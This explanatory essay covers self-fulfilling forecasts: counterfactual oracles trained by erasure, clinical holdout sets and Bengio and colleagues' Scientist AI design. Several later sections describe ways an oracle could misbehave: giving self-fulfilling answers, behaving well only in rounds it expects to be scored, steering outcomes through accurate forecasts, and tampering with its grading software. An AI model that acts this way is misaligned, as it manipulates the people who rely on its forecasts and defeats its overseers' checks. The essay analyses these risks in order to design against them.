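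The replacement can also determine whether a question has a useful answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tries the treatment in the erased rounds too. Similarly, if investors would never fund a company without an encouraging forecast, an oracle trained on erased rounds will predict that the company will probably fail, however good its product is.

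### Rare events and distant ones

An oracle that answers thousands of similar questions can withhold some forecasts with little loss, but this is harder with recession forecasts because there are so few. If the Board publishes every quarter and erases one forecast in ten, it can score only one every two and a half years. Estimating a 10 percent chance with a standard error of three percentage points takes 100 scored forecasts, or 250 years.

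Armstrong and O'Rourke let the operators ask many questions in one erased round and add up the scores. The Board could hide its forecasts of unemployment, investment and bank failures along with the recession forecast. This provides more data, though less than the same number of separate rounds would, since one shock can affect all the answers. The oracle could also learn from more frequent events, such as recessions in individual regions, but the Board would then be relying on the oracle to generalise.

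Operators have to keep the forecast hidden until the outcome arrives, which takes a long time for distant events. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) mentions the question of how to have a healthy climate in 100 years. Waiting a century for each score is too slow for training, and following bad advice in the meantime could be very harmful. The paper describes an alternative in which two systems debate and a person picks the winner. This gives a reward immediately, but it rewards whatever persuades the judge, so it doesn't measure what would have happened without the forecast.

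### Patients without risk scores

Medical statisticians have studied in more detail what is lost by withholding forecasts, because hospitals use risk scores that go out of date. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) describe a score that correctly identifies a drug as raising the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer patients are admitted. A new score trained on these patients' original prescriptions and later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger. If hospitals keep updating this way, the scores may settle where the predicted risk matches the risk after doctors act on it, or they may swing between two values. A prediction can instead cause the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who withdraw life-saving treatment because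 a model predicts that the patient will die.

Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a holdout set, a group of patients for whom doctors receive no score, and training the next version of the score on that group. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues develop the idea in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022). They want the score to estimate a patient's risk under ordinary care when doctors have no score, which is the no-forecast baseline.

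They warn that patients who had a score but received no treatment are no substitute for patients whose scores were withheld. Suppose a group of patients has an average risk of 20 percent without treatment. Half have a warning sign that doctors can see but the score leaves out, and their risk is 30 percent, while the others' is 10 percent. If doctors treat everyone with the sign, the untreated patients all come from the 10 percent group, and a score trained on them will estimate the whole group's risk at 10 percent instead of 20.

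A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as:

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost of treating a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score trained on n patients. They apply this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one estimation method gives a best holdout set of 10,271 women, about 2.6 percent, with 8,172 expected cases. Another gives 13,313 women, with 8,164 cases, so the exact size evidently matters little near the optimum. They had no access to the original patient records and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with n, so the figures are only a guide.

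They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total excess loss from a holdout strategy can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size, while the loss from never updating, or from updating on patients who had scores, grows at least in proportion to N. The share of people who need to go without scores shrinks as the population grows.

Those people still take on the risk of going without a score for everyone else's benefit. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways of choosing them. A simple lottery gives the least biased data, but patients don't consent to it. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but care then differs between places. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ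 from other patients, so the next score may be worse for groups that seldom volunteer. Chislett and colleagues argue that holdout sets are generally necessary for updating scores, though they are not yet standard practice. They think even a patient's consent may not justify withholding a score when doing so would put the patient at serious risk.

Doctors can also apply what they learn from scores to patients who don't have one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this tolerable if the change in doctors' habits lasts, since it then becomes part of ordinary care. They also mention giving the held-out patients a placeholder score based on expert opinion, without telling doctors which scores are placeholders. But this changes the target, just as displaying a number does in Armstrong's simulation. For the patients with asthma, whose death rate is 20 − 0.75p percent when the score is p, a placeholder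 of 10 percent would produce a death rate of 12.5 percent, and the next score would be based on that figure.

### A score that everyone already uses

Scotland's health service did not set a group aside. Since 2012 or 2013, it has calculated a monthly score, SPARRA version 3, for almost the whole population to estimate each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained version 4 on records from about 4.8 million residents. They wanted to estimate the risk when family doctors have no score, but family doctors across Scotland could already see version 3 and act on it.

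The workaround is to show doctors the higher of the two scores. Version 3 dates from a time when earlier versions covered less than 30 percent of the population, so it is close to a forecast of what would happen if doctors saw no score. If version 4 gives a patient a low risk only because doctors have been acting on version 3, they still see the higher version 3 score. This method is slightly less accurate.

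This protects patients against one error but doesn't recover the baseline, which is the risk without a score. Suppose a patient's baseline risk has risen from 20 percent in 2012 to 30 percent now, and doctors' response to version 3 brings it down to 15 percent. The doctor sees the higher of the old score, 20, and the new one, 15. Researchers could measure the 30 percent risk only in patients without scores. Scotland is probably not unusual, since *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that models in clinical use often lack a plan for updating.

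Holdout sets suit medicine because one patient's score usually has little effect on another patient's health. Investors, however, choose between companies. If an oracle withholds its forecast for one startup but publishes favorable ones for its rivals, investors may move money to the rivals. The oracle will then learn how a startup does when only that startup's forecast is missing, which may be worse than how it would do if there were no forecasts. The Board would have to withhold a recession forecast from the whole economy to learn what happens without it.

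### Forecasters who withhold at different times

Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking a second oracle an erased question doesn't help if other people also run oracles. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagines several groups that each run a counterfactual oracle and randomly select which forecasts to erase, independently of the other groups. When one oracle's forecast is hidden, people still see the others', so each oracle is trained on outcomes that the other oracles' forecasts influenced.

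In the recession example, suppose the Board and a private bank each train an oracle by erasure, and firms that can see only one forecast react to it as they would to the Board's. If the two never erase in the same round, the Board's oracle learns 10 + 0.6y, where y is the bank's forecast, and the bank's oracle learns 10 + 0.6x, where x is the Board's. Both settle at 25 percent, the self-consistent forecast. Both forecasts therefore include the full effect of publication, even though each oracle is trained only on rounds in which nobody saw its forecast.

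If each erases one round in ten independently, both forecasts are sometimes missing at once. The shared forecast x then satisfies:

x = 10 + 0.6 × 0.9 × x

The solution is about 21.7 percent. If both forecasters use the same random draw, so that they always erase together, they learn the true baseline of 10 percent. The commenter suggests this kind of coordination, but it requires rivals to cooperate, and one forecaster who never withholds can keep the others from learning the baseline.

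For the startup, two oracles whose forecasts are never withheld at the same time would settle at either 0.1 or 0.9. If both started at the baseline of 0.4, they would fall to 0.1.

### A model that works out its own influence

A capable oracle might infer that a forecast of 0.9 would come true if investors read it, even if its training contained no example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Erasure can't prevent this inference, but it does penalise the oracle for acting on it. If the oracle reports 0.9 for the founder's company and the draw then hides the report, its average penalty is 0.49 instead of 0.24.

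This deterrent works only if the oracle can't tell which forecasts will be hidden. Otherwise, it could behave well in the scored rounds and differently in the others. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme, in which any case may be chosen for training after the system has answered.

Rare misbehaviour can still go uncorrected. Suppose an oracle gives a self-fulfilling answer to one question in 10,000, and the operators erase one answer in 100. Training will penalise such an answer about once in a million questions. The operators could erase more often when the stakes are high, but that is when people most want the forecast.

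A model might also optimize for its scores in later rounds. It could then use a published forecast to make the world more predictable, and be rewarded when the operators withhold a later one. For example, if its published forecasts discouraged investors from funding an entire industry, its withheld forecasts that companies in that industry would fail would almost all be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof rules this out by assuming that the oracle optimizes only for its score in the current round.

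Commenters on the forum post disagree about how safe that assumption is. Ordinary gradient training adjusts the model to do better in the current round and has no obvious mechanism for rewarding plans that span several rounds. Methods that keep the copies of a model that score best over a long period do reward such plans. Some commenters think even ordinary training might produce a model with longer-term goals, if such models are simpler or easier for training to find. Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model might tamper with the grading software, which is itself a physical system. A model whose goal is accuracy and one whose goal is a high recorded score behave identically until the second can cheat, so developers can't tell from the scores which one they have trained.

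### Erasure inside the model

The operators wouldn't have to withhold any real forecasts if they could calculate what would happen without one. Everitt and colleagues represent the counterfactual oracle with a twin network, a diagram of two copies of the world that share background causes. People read the forecast in only one copy, and the oracle's reward depends only on the other. No chain of causes leads from the published forecast to the reward, so the oracle can't increase its reward by making its forecast come true.

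Because the real copy and the silent copy share causes, what happens in the real one is evidence about the silent one. Suppose luck gives each company a random number between 0 and 1, the same in both copies, and the company succeeds if the number is below its chance of success. The startup's chance is 0.9 if the oracle publishes that forecast and 0.4 if it publishes nothing. If the startup fails after the forecast, its number is above 0.9, so it would also have failed under silence. If it succeeds, its number is below 0.9, and the chance that it is also below 0.4 is 0.4/0.9, or about 44 percent. Averaging over both results gives 0.9 × (0.4/0.9) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.4, which matches the startup's chance of success under silence.

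In principle, developers could score every published forecast against the silent copy and withhold nothing. A twin network specifies what to reward, but developers still have to find the data, because the calculation uses the figure of 0.4, which the oracle is supposed to be learning, and assumes that luck carries over from one copy to the other in a particular way.

Holtman proposes a version in which the forecast is erased only in what he calls the planning world. The oracle learns how the world works from real observations. It then builds this planning world, a model in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts what happens there and displays that answer on the real screen, so real people always get a forecast.

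Holtman acknowledges that the learning system has to predict what people do when they see a blank screen, even though its records contain no examples of this. He suggests using occasions when the oracle answered a different question and the answer gave people no information about the present one. For example, if the oracle spent a day answering questions about the weather, investors had no forecast for any startup that day.

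Such records could help, but people don't choose their questions at random. Suppose founders consult the oracle only about promising companies, which have a 40 percent chance of success without a forecast, while the others have a 20 percent chance. An oracle that learned only from the others would forecast 20 percent for the founder's company, unless its data included whatever made her company promising. A random draw avoids this problem because it hides forecasts for promising and unpromising companies alike. Without real erasures, the error could also persist indefinitely, since no outcome would ever contradict it.

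### Using data from before the oracle existed

Old records seem to provide erasures without anyone having to withhold a forecast from investors. The founder's oracle learned from ten thousand startups that succeeded or failed before it existed.

Old data go out of date, though sometimes slowly. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained a model on Scottish records up to May 2014 and found that its performance did not decline significantly over the next three years. Doctors were using version 3 throughout, so this shows that the risk was stable with a score in place, though the risk without one may have changed more. Old data can also contain the effects of other people's forecasts. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that some women in the original pre-eclampsia data may have received aspirin because their doctors were already worried about them, which would make their untreated risk look too low.

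A more basic limitation is that old records can't show whether a model has learned to forecast what happens if its forecast is withheld or what happens if it is published. With random erasure, a model that forecasts the outcome after publication would make large errors on the hidden forecasts, and it couldn't avoid them by detecting which cases were old.

Developers can train mostly on old data and withhold a few forecasts to check the result. Suppose an oracle gives a forecast of 0.1 to a group of companies like the founder's, and the developers want to know whether that is their chance of success when the forecast is withheld. If they withhold 20 of these forecasts, they should see about two successes if the chance is 0.1 and about eight if it is 0.4. Treating five or more successes as evidence for 0.4 would give the right answer about 95 percent of the time, whichever is true. A company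 that forecasts for thousands of startups could run this check within a year or two. The Board would need 50 years to collect 20 cases if it withheld one in ten of its quarterly forecasts.

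## Training a model of how the world reacts to forecasts

With a stop-gradient, the economist's forecast settles at 25 percent, and with erasure it settles at 10 percent. The training method therefore determines which forecast the reporter gets when she asks for one "based only on fundamentals". Developers could instead train a model to estimate the reaction function, then choose the forecast with a separate rule that people can read and change.

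Suppose an oracle once published a 0.9 forecast that a company would succeed, and it did. The developers ask the model for the company's chance of success given a published forecast of 0.9, and score its answer against the outcome. The model's answer can't influence an outcome that has already happened, and the published forecast is fixed by the question. An ordinary proper scoring rule therefore rewards the model for giving its true estimate of R(0.9).

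### A Predictor and a Scaffold

Bengio and colleagues separate the two jobs in this way in a design called Scientist AI. A neural network, the Predictor, estimates probabilities, and a separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. If y is the event and x is the background information, the Scaffold can ask the Predictor for:

Q(y | x, do(publish q))

This is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of y if somebody sets the published number to q from outside. The Scaffold can also replace q with "noprediction", which means it publishes nothing. For the founder's startup, an accurate Predictor would output 0.31 when q is 0.4, 0.9 when q is 0.9, and 0.4 for noprediction.

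The "do" keeps the Predictor from treating a hypothetical forecast of 0.1 as evidence that the startup's product is poor. Bengio and colleagues require a hypothetical forecast to change only the Predictor's estimates of later events. They suggest teaching this partly by creating small, harmless cases in which published predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

### What the Scaffold publishes

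Bengio and colleagues call a forecast consistent if the Predictor would still give the same number after allowing for the effect of publishing it:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

This is the equation R(p) = p with the Predictor's estimate in place of the real reaction function. The Scaffold can test candidate numbers without publishing any of them. By asking the Predictor about 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, it would find that 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are consistent for the startup.

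When several numbers are consistent, the Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people have audited. Bengio and colleagues suggest, for example, preferring the number with the lowest predicted probability of a harm the designers have specified. When no number is consistent, the Scaffold can publish one that roughly minimises the gap between q and the Predictor's answer.

In the bank example, the government rescues the bank if the forecast is 50 percent or more. Publishing 50 percent therefore lowers the chance of failure to 10 percent, a gap of 40 points, while publishing 49.9 percent leaves the chance at 90 percent, a gap of 40.1 points. The two forecasts are almost equally inaccurate, so a Scaffold that only roughly minimises the gap could publish either, even though the bank is far more likely to fail after one than the other. It needs a criterion about harm here too.

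The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of the specified harm too far above the odds if it published nothing. For example, if a forecast of 25 percent raises the odds of a recession from 1:9 to 1:3, it triples them, and a Board that tolerated at most a doubling would withhold it. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, but acknowledge that it carries its own risks in some settings. If the Scaffold withheld only alarming forecasts, people would read its silence as bad news too, which would raise the baseline odds of harm when it publishes nothing.

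### Three meanings, one model

Once the Predictor has learned R, each thing the founder might mean by "based only on fundamentals" becomes a calculation.

| What the founder wants | What the Scaffold calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen if nobody published a forecast | The Predictor's answer for noprediction | 0.4 |
| The accurate forecast that depends least on publication | The solution of R(q) = q nearest the baseline, in percentage points | 0.1 |
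| An accurate forecast that survives small changes | The solutions at which the slope of R is between −1 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

The Scaffold can find the slope at 0.9 by querying the Predictor at 0.89 and 0.91. The Predictor returns about 0.892 and 0.908, so the outcome moves about 0.8 times as far as the forecast. The Scaffold could also use the Predictor to calculate the neutral forecast of 0.486 or the interval that Heitzig's rule produces, so nobody has to retrain the Predictor if the founder changes her mind about what she wants.

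These calculations differ in how sensitive they are to errors. If the Predictor's estimates are all half a percentage point too low, its baseline is wrong by half a point. But the same error eliminates the two upper consistent forecasts, just as a real drop of half a point would, so the Scaffold doesn't find 0.8 and 0.9, even though either forecast would have come true.

### Training without regard to consequences

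The Predictor's answers still affect what the Scaffold publishes, so a Predictor with a preference about the startup's future could slant its estimates of R. Bengio and colleagues try to keep such preferences from developing by requiring "consequence-invariant" training, meaning that no update to the Predictor, and no choice between saved versions of it, may depend on the effects of publishing its answers.

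This rules out some ordinary engineering practices. Developers couldn't deploy two versions for a month and keep the one with the smaller error, because that would favor a version that made outcomes more predictable. They could add records of that month to a larger dataset for a later training run. If the records include each published forecast, the next Predictor can learn what followed it instead of attributing the forecast's influence to the company itself.

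*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account of the same project, explains the reasoning behind the rule. If training can't distinguish estimates that led to good outcomes from estimates that led to bad ones, it can't teach the Predictor to favour either. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of publishing a number, but it gets no reward for bringing them about.

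Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement as a mathematical symmetry. The symmetry involves swapping possible futures that share the same past and that the Predictor's starting assumptions treat as equally likely. Training must treat a Predictor and its counterpart with those futures swapped alike, and an ideal Predictor's answers don't change under the swap.

They illustrate this with a random walk. A marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each step, an oracle publishes the probability that the marker will move right. If the published number is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the real probability. Otherwise, the real probability is the nearer limit. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore self-consistent.

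An oracle could steer the marker to +10 by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The marker would rise half a step per turn on average and reach 10 after about 20 turns. All the forecasts would be correct, so checking their accuracy wouldn't reveal the steering.

The symmetry condition does rule out the steering oracle. Left and right are mirror images in this world, so the published chances of a step to the right at positions z and −z must add up to 1. The steering oracle publishes 3/4 at both 5 and −5, which adds up to 1.5.

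Bengio and colleagues state two limits to this protection. Zero is its own mirror image, so an oracle can still hold the marker near zero by publishing 3/4 to the left of it and 1/4 to the right. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and on whether the Predictor's language can describe the mirrored events, which they don't analyse. A company's success and failure aren't mirror images the way left and right are, so it's unclear how much the condition would rule out for the founder's oracle.

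### What remains to be built

Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for a Predictor but do not present a finished system. They say the formal version of consequence-invariance is a strong requirement that is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. They argue that rewarding a Predictor for bringing about preferred futures would violate this requirement, but they leave open exactly how it relates to the informal rule about updates and saved versions.

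Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that share. Nobody can calculate either quantity directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors could refute a claim that the share is small, but a search can't prove the claim. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes surrounding the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

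A more immediate difficulty, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, is that developers don't yet know how to ensure that the Predictor accurately answers what would happen if it published a different number. Heitzig lists the same problem among his open questions, because an outcome can be observed only for the report that an oracle actually makes.

### Why ordinary records are not enough

Suppose the Board has always published the self-consistent forecast. In the one-equation model, where z is the strain on banks, this forecast is 5z percent. The real chance of a recession is 2z + 0.6f, where f is the published forecast. A strain of 5 always goes with a forecast of 25 percent and a chance of 25 percent, and a strain of 6 always goes with 30 and 30. At least three models fit these records perfectly:

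| Model | Chance at z = 5 with no forecast | Chance at z = 5 after a forecast of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2z + 0.6f | 10% | 16% |
| 5z | 25% | 25% |
| f | 0% | 10% |

The first model is correct. In the second, forecasts have no effect, and in the third, every forecast comes true. Another century of the same records wouldn't help the economist tell them apart. All three models imply that a forecast of 25 percent is right when the strain is 5, so she can be confident of that, but she has learned nothing about the baseline.

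*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a general version of this result. If a forecaster always publishes the same number for the same facts, and those facts also affect the outcome directly, no one can determine the forecast's own effect from the records without further assumptions.

They also tested what happens when developers ignore the problem. Using real census data with simulated reactions to forecasts, they trained one model on the facts alone and another on the facts and the published forecasts. When they then changed the forecasting rule, the second model did worse than the first, even with 200,000 records to learn from, because it had attributed the whole outcome to the forecast, much like the third model in the table.

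A model trained without the forecasts also becomes inaccurate whenever the forecasting rule changes, and its errors are larger the more strongly people react to forecasts. Developers therefore need to record every forecast along with its outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that public datasets rarely include this information.

### Publishing different numbers at random

The Board could tell the three models apart by adding a random error u to its forecasts. If it publishes 5z + u, the chance of a recession is 5z + 0.6u. The second model predicts 5z and the third predicts 5z + u, so both would soon prove wrong. In the census experiments, even a little random noise was enough for the model to learn the correct relationship.

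The Board has far less data than those experiments had. If it randomly raised or lowered each forecast by two percentage points, it would need about 47,000 comparable forecasts to estimate the slope of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1. Shifting each forecast by 20 points would reduce that to about 430, but the Board would then publish 5 or 45 percent when it believed 25 percent was right. At one forecast per quarter, even 430 would take more than a century.

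Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study the easier problem of detecting whether forecasts have any effect at all. Before training a model, developers randomly assign one of two predictions to each case and compare the outcomes. With the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. Comparing startups that receive forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 takes about 98 companies per group. Comparing recession forecasts of 20 and 25 percent, which lead to chances of 22 and 25 percent, takes about 1,530 years per group. With groups of these sizes, the test would still detect the effect only about half the time, because the formula puts the expected result at the threshold for significance. Gower-Winter and Krempl use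 the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available number of cases. A developer who finds no effect may have missed one this small.

Random forecasts can also harm people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment, which regulators wouldn't currently allow. The founder could fairly complain if the oracle published 0.1 for her company as an experiment. The developers could warn investors that some forecasts are random, but investors would then trust the oracle less. The experiment would therefore underestimate how strongly they react to a forecast they believe.

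### Learning from existing variation

Developers can sometimes learn the effect of forecasts without randomising, if they are willing to make assumptions. One approach relies on the forecasting rule being more complicated than the direct effect of the facts. Suppose the Board publishes 4z + 0.2z² percent. The chance of a recession is then:

2z + 0.6 × (4z + 0.2z²) = 4.4z + 0.12z²

If the economist knows that strain's own effect on recessions is linear, all of the curvature must come from the forecast. Dividing 0.12 by 0.2 gives the slope of the forecast's effect, 0.6, and subtracting the forecast's contribution leaves the baseline of 2z. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think that modern machine-learning models are often complicated enough for this to work. But the method gives a wrong answer if strain's own effect is curved. The records would be identical if forecasts had no effect and strain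 alone produced 4.4z + 0.12z².

Another approach compares people on either side of a cut-off. If a hospital labels patients "high risk" when their score is above some level, those just above and just below it are nearly alike apart from the label. A jump in death rates at the cut-off therefore shows the label's effect, but only for patients near the cut-off, unless the label affects everyone by the same amount.

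Developers can also study the response that carries the forecast's effect. In the startup example based on Boeken and colleagues' conditional forecasts, a forecast matters only through funding, and the chance of success is 95 percent with funding and 5 percent without it. If F(q) is the chance that investors provide funding after a forecast of q, then:

R(q) = 0.05 + 0.9 × F(q)

For example, if investors fund 29 percent of comparable companies after a forecast of 0.4, R(0.4) is about 0.31. Investors may decide within weeks, while success can take years, so the developers could learn R much sooner by observing funding decisions.

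Bengio and colleagues rely on the broader assumption that future events follow causal mechanisms that already operated in the past. Their Predictor might then learn how investors will react to an oracle from how they reacted to analysts' ratings. That seems a reasonable first guess, but investors may trust an oracle much more or much less than an analyst.

All these methods become less reliable for forecasts far from those people have seen. Developers who randomize forecasts between 0.85 and 0.95 can't learn what would happen at 0.1 unless they assume a shape for R. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a forecasting rule in small steps and collecting new data along the way.

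Experiments that change one forecast at a time have the same weakness as holdout sets when investors choose between companies. Raising one startup's forecast could win it funding that would have gone to a rival, but raising both forecasts by the same amount might change nothing. An experiment that raised only one would therefore greatly overstate the effect of making the oracle more optimistic about every company. The same problem arises with recommendations to drivers because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, one driver's travel time depends on the recommendations that other drivers receive.

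### How much data each meaning needs

Estimating the baseline takes the least data, because the developers only have to observe what happens when nobody publishes a forecast. They have to publish forecasts above and below 0.9 to measure the slope there, and they need to know the whole curve to find every self-consistent forecast. The table shows roughly how many companies identical to the founder's each estimate requires, assuming that two values can be told apart if they differ by at least two standard errors.

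| Aim | Forecasts to publish | Companies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the baseline with a standard error of 3 points | None | 270 |
| Show that the slope near 0.9 is below 1 | 0.85 and 0.95 | 3,200 |
| Show that R rises above the diagonal between 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.85 | 23,000 |

The last number is so large because R(0.85) is only about 0.855. If the developers can't distinguish it from 0.85 or slightly less, they can't be sure that the curve crosses the diagonal at 0.8 and 0.9 at all. Checking a single forecast takes far fewer companies. The developers could have the oracle publish 0.9 for a few hundred and check whether about nine in ten succeed, but this wouldn't show whether 0.1 would also have come true.

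Assuming a shape for R greatly reduces the data needed. The two-round retraining calculation needs only two forecasts because it assumes that R is a straight line. But for the startup, a straight line through the chances that follow forecasts of 0 and 1 has one self-consistent forecast, 0.5, which would be wrong by about 8 points.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this trade-off for machine-learning models that developers tune to perform well after deployment. If developers assume the wrong shape for people's reactions, part of the error is permanent, but the rest shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. If they assume no particular shape, the error can eventually disappear, but it shrinks very slowly when the model has many adjustable parameters. With nine parameters, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data in the second case, while halving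 the non-permanent part in the first takes about four times as much. A slightly wrong model of R can therefore be the better choice when data are scarce.

### Who should choose the rule

Even a perfect model of R doesn't determine which forecast the Scaffold should publish. Under Bengio and colleagues' criterion, the Scaffold could choose the less harmful of the self-consistent forecasts. This works well if people agree about what counts as harm, but they may not agree in the startup's case. If the harm is that the company fails, the Scaffold should publish 0.9, because the chance of failure is then 10 percent rather than 90 percent. If the harm is that investors lose their money, it should publish 0.1. In the version where forecasts affect the outcome only through funding, the chance that investors fund the company and it then fails is about 0.3 percent after a forecast of 0.1 and almost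 5 percent after a forecast of 0.9.

A fixed mathematical rule avoids this dispute. Heitzig offers his set-valued rule as a criterion for the Scaffold, since it leaves nothing to decide once someone has chosen the kind of set to report. Auditors could check it by repeating the calculation. He acknowledges that the rule doesn't quite fit, because Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold publishes a single output, while his oracle publishes a set.

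Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the prediction that "commits the least about the future", which would also ignore consequences. But they don't say how to measure commitment. If commitment means certainty, the Scaffold would publish 0.8 for the startup. Of the three self-consistent forecasts, that one is closest to even odds, but it is also the only unstable one.

The main objection to a rule that ignores consequences is that accurate forecasts can have bad consequences, as Perdomo points out. When almost everyone agrees which outcome is worse, as with a bank failure, it is hard to see why a forecaster choosing between two equally accurate numbers should ignore that agreement. A harm criterion seems better suited to such cases, and a fixed rule to cases where the people affected want different outcomes.

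The choice matters more when the publisher can move the outcome further. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this called performative power, the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's outcomes by acting differently. If the Board publishes only self-consistent forecasts, it must choose between 25 percent and silence, a difference of 15 points. An oracle under the same restriction can move the startup's chance by 80 points, so the founder has much more reason than the reporter to ask who wrote the Scaffold's criteria.

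Auditors can confirm that the Scaffold applied its criteria correctly to the Predictor's answers. They can't easily check whether those answers are right, since most concern forecasts that nobody has published. The founder could choose the rule herself by telling the Scaffold which meaning of "based only on fundamentals" she has in mind. But her investors will read the result too, and if she knows roughly what R looks like, she has an incentive to pick whichever meaning gives the highest number.
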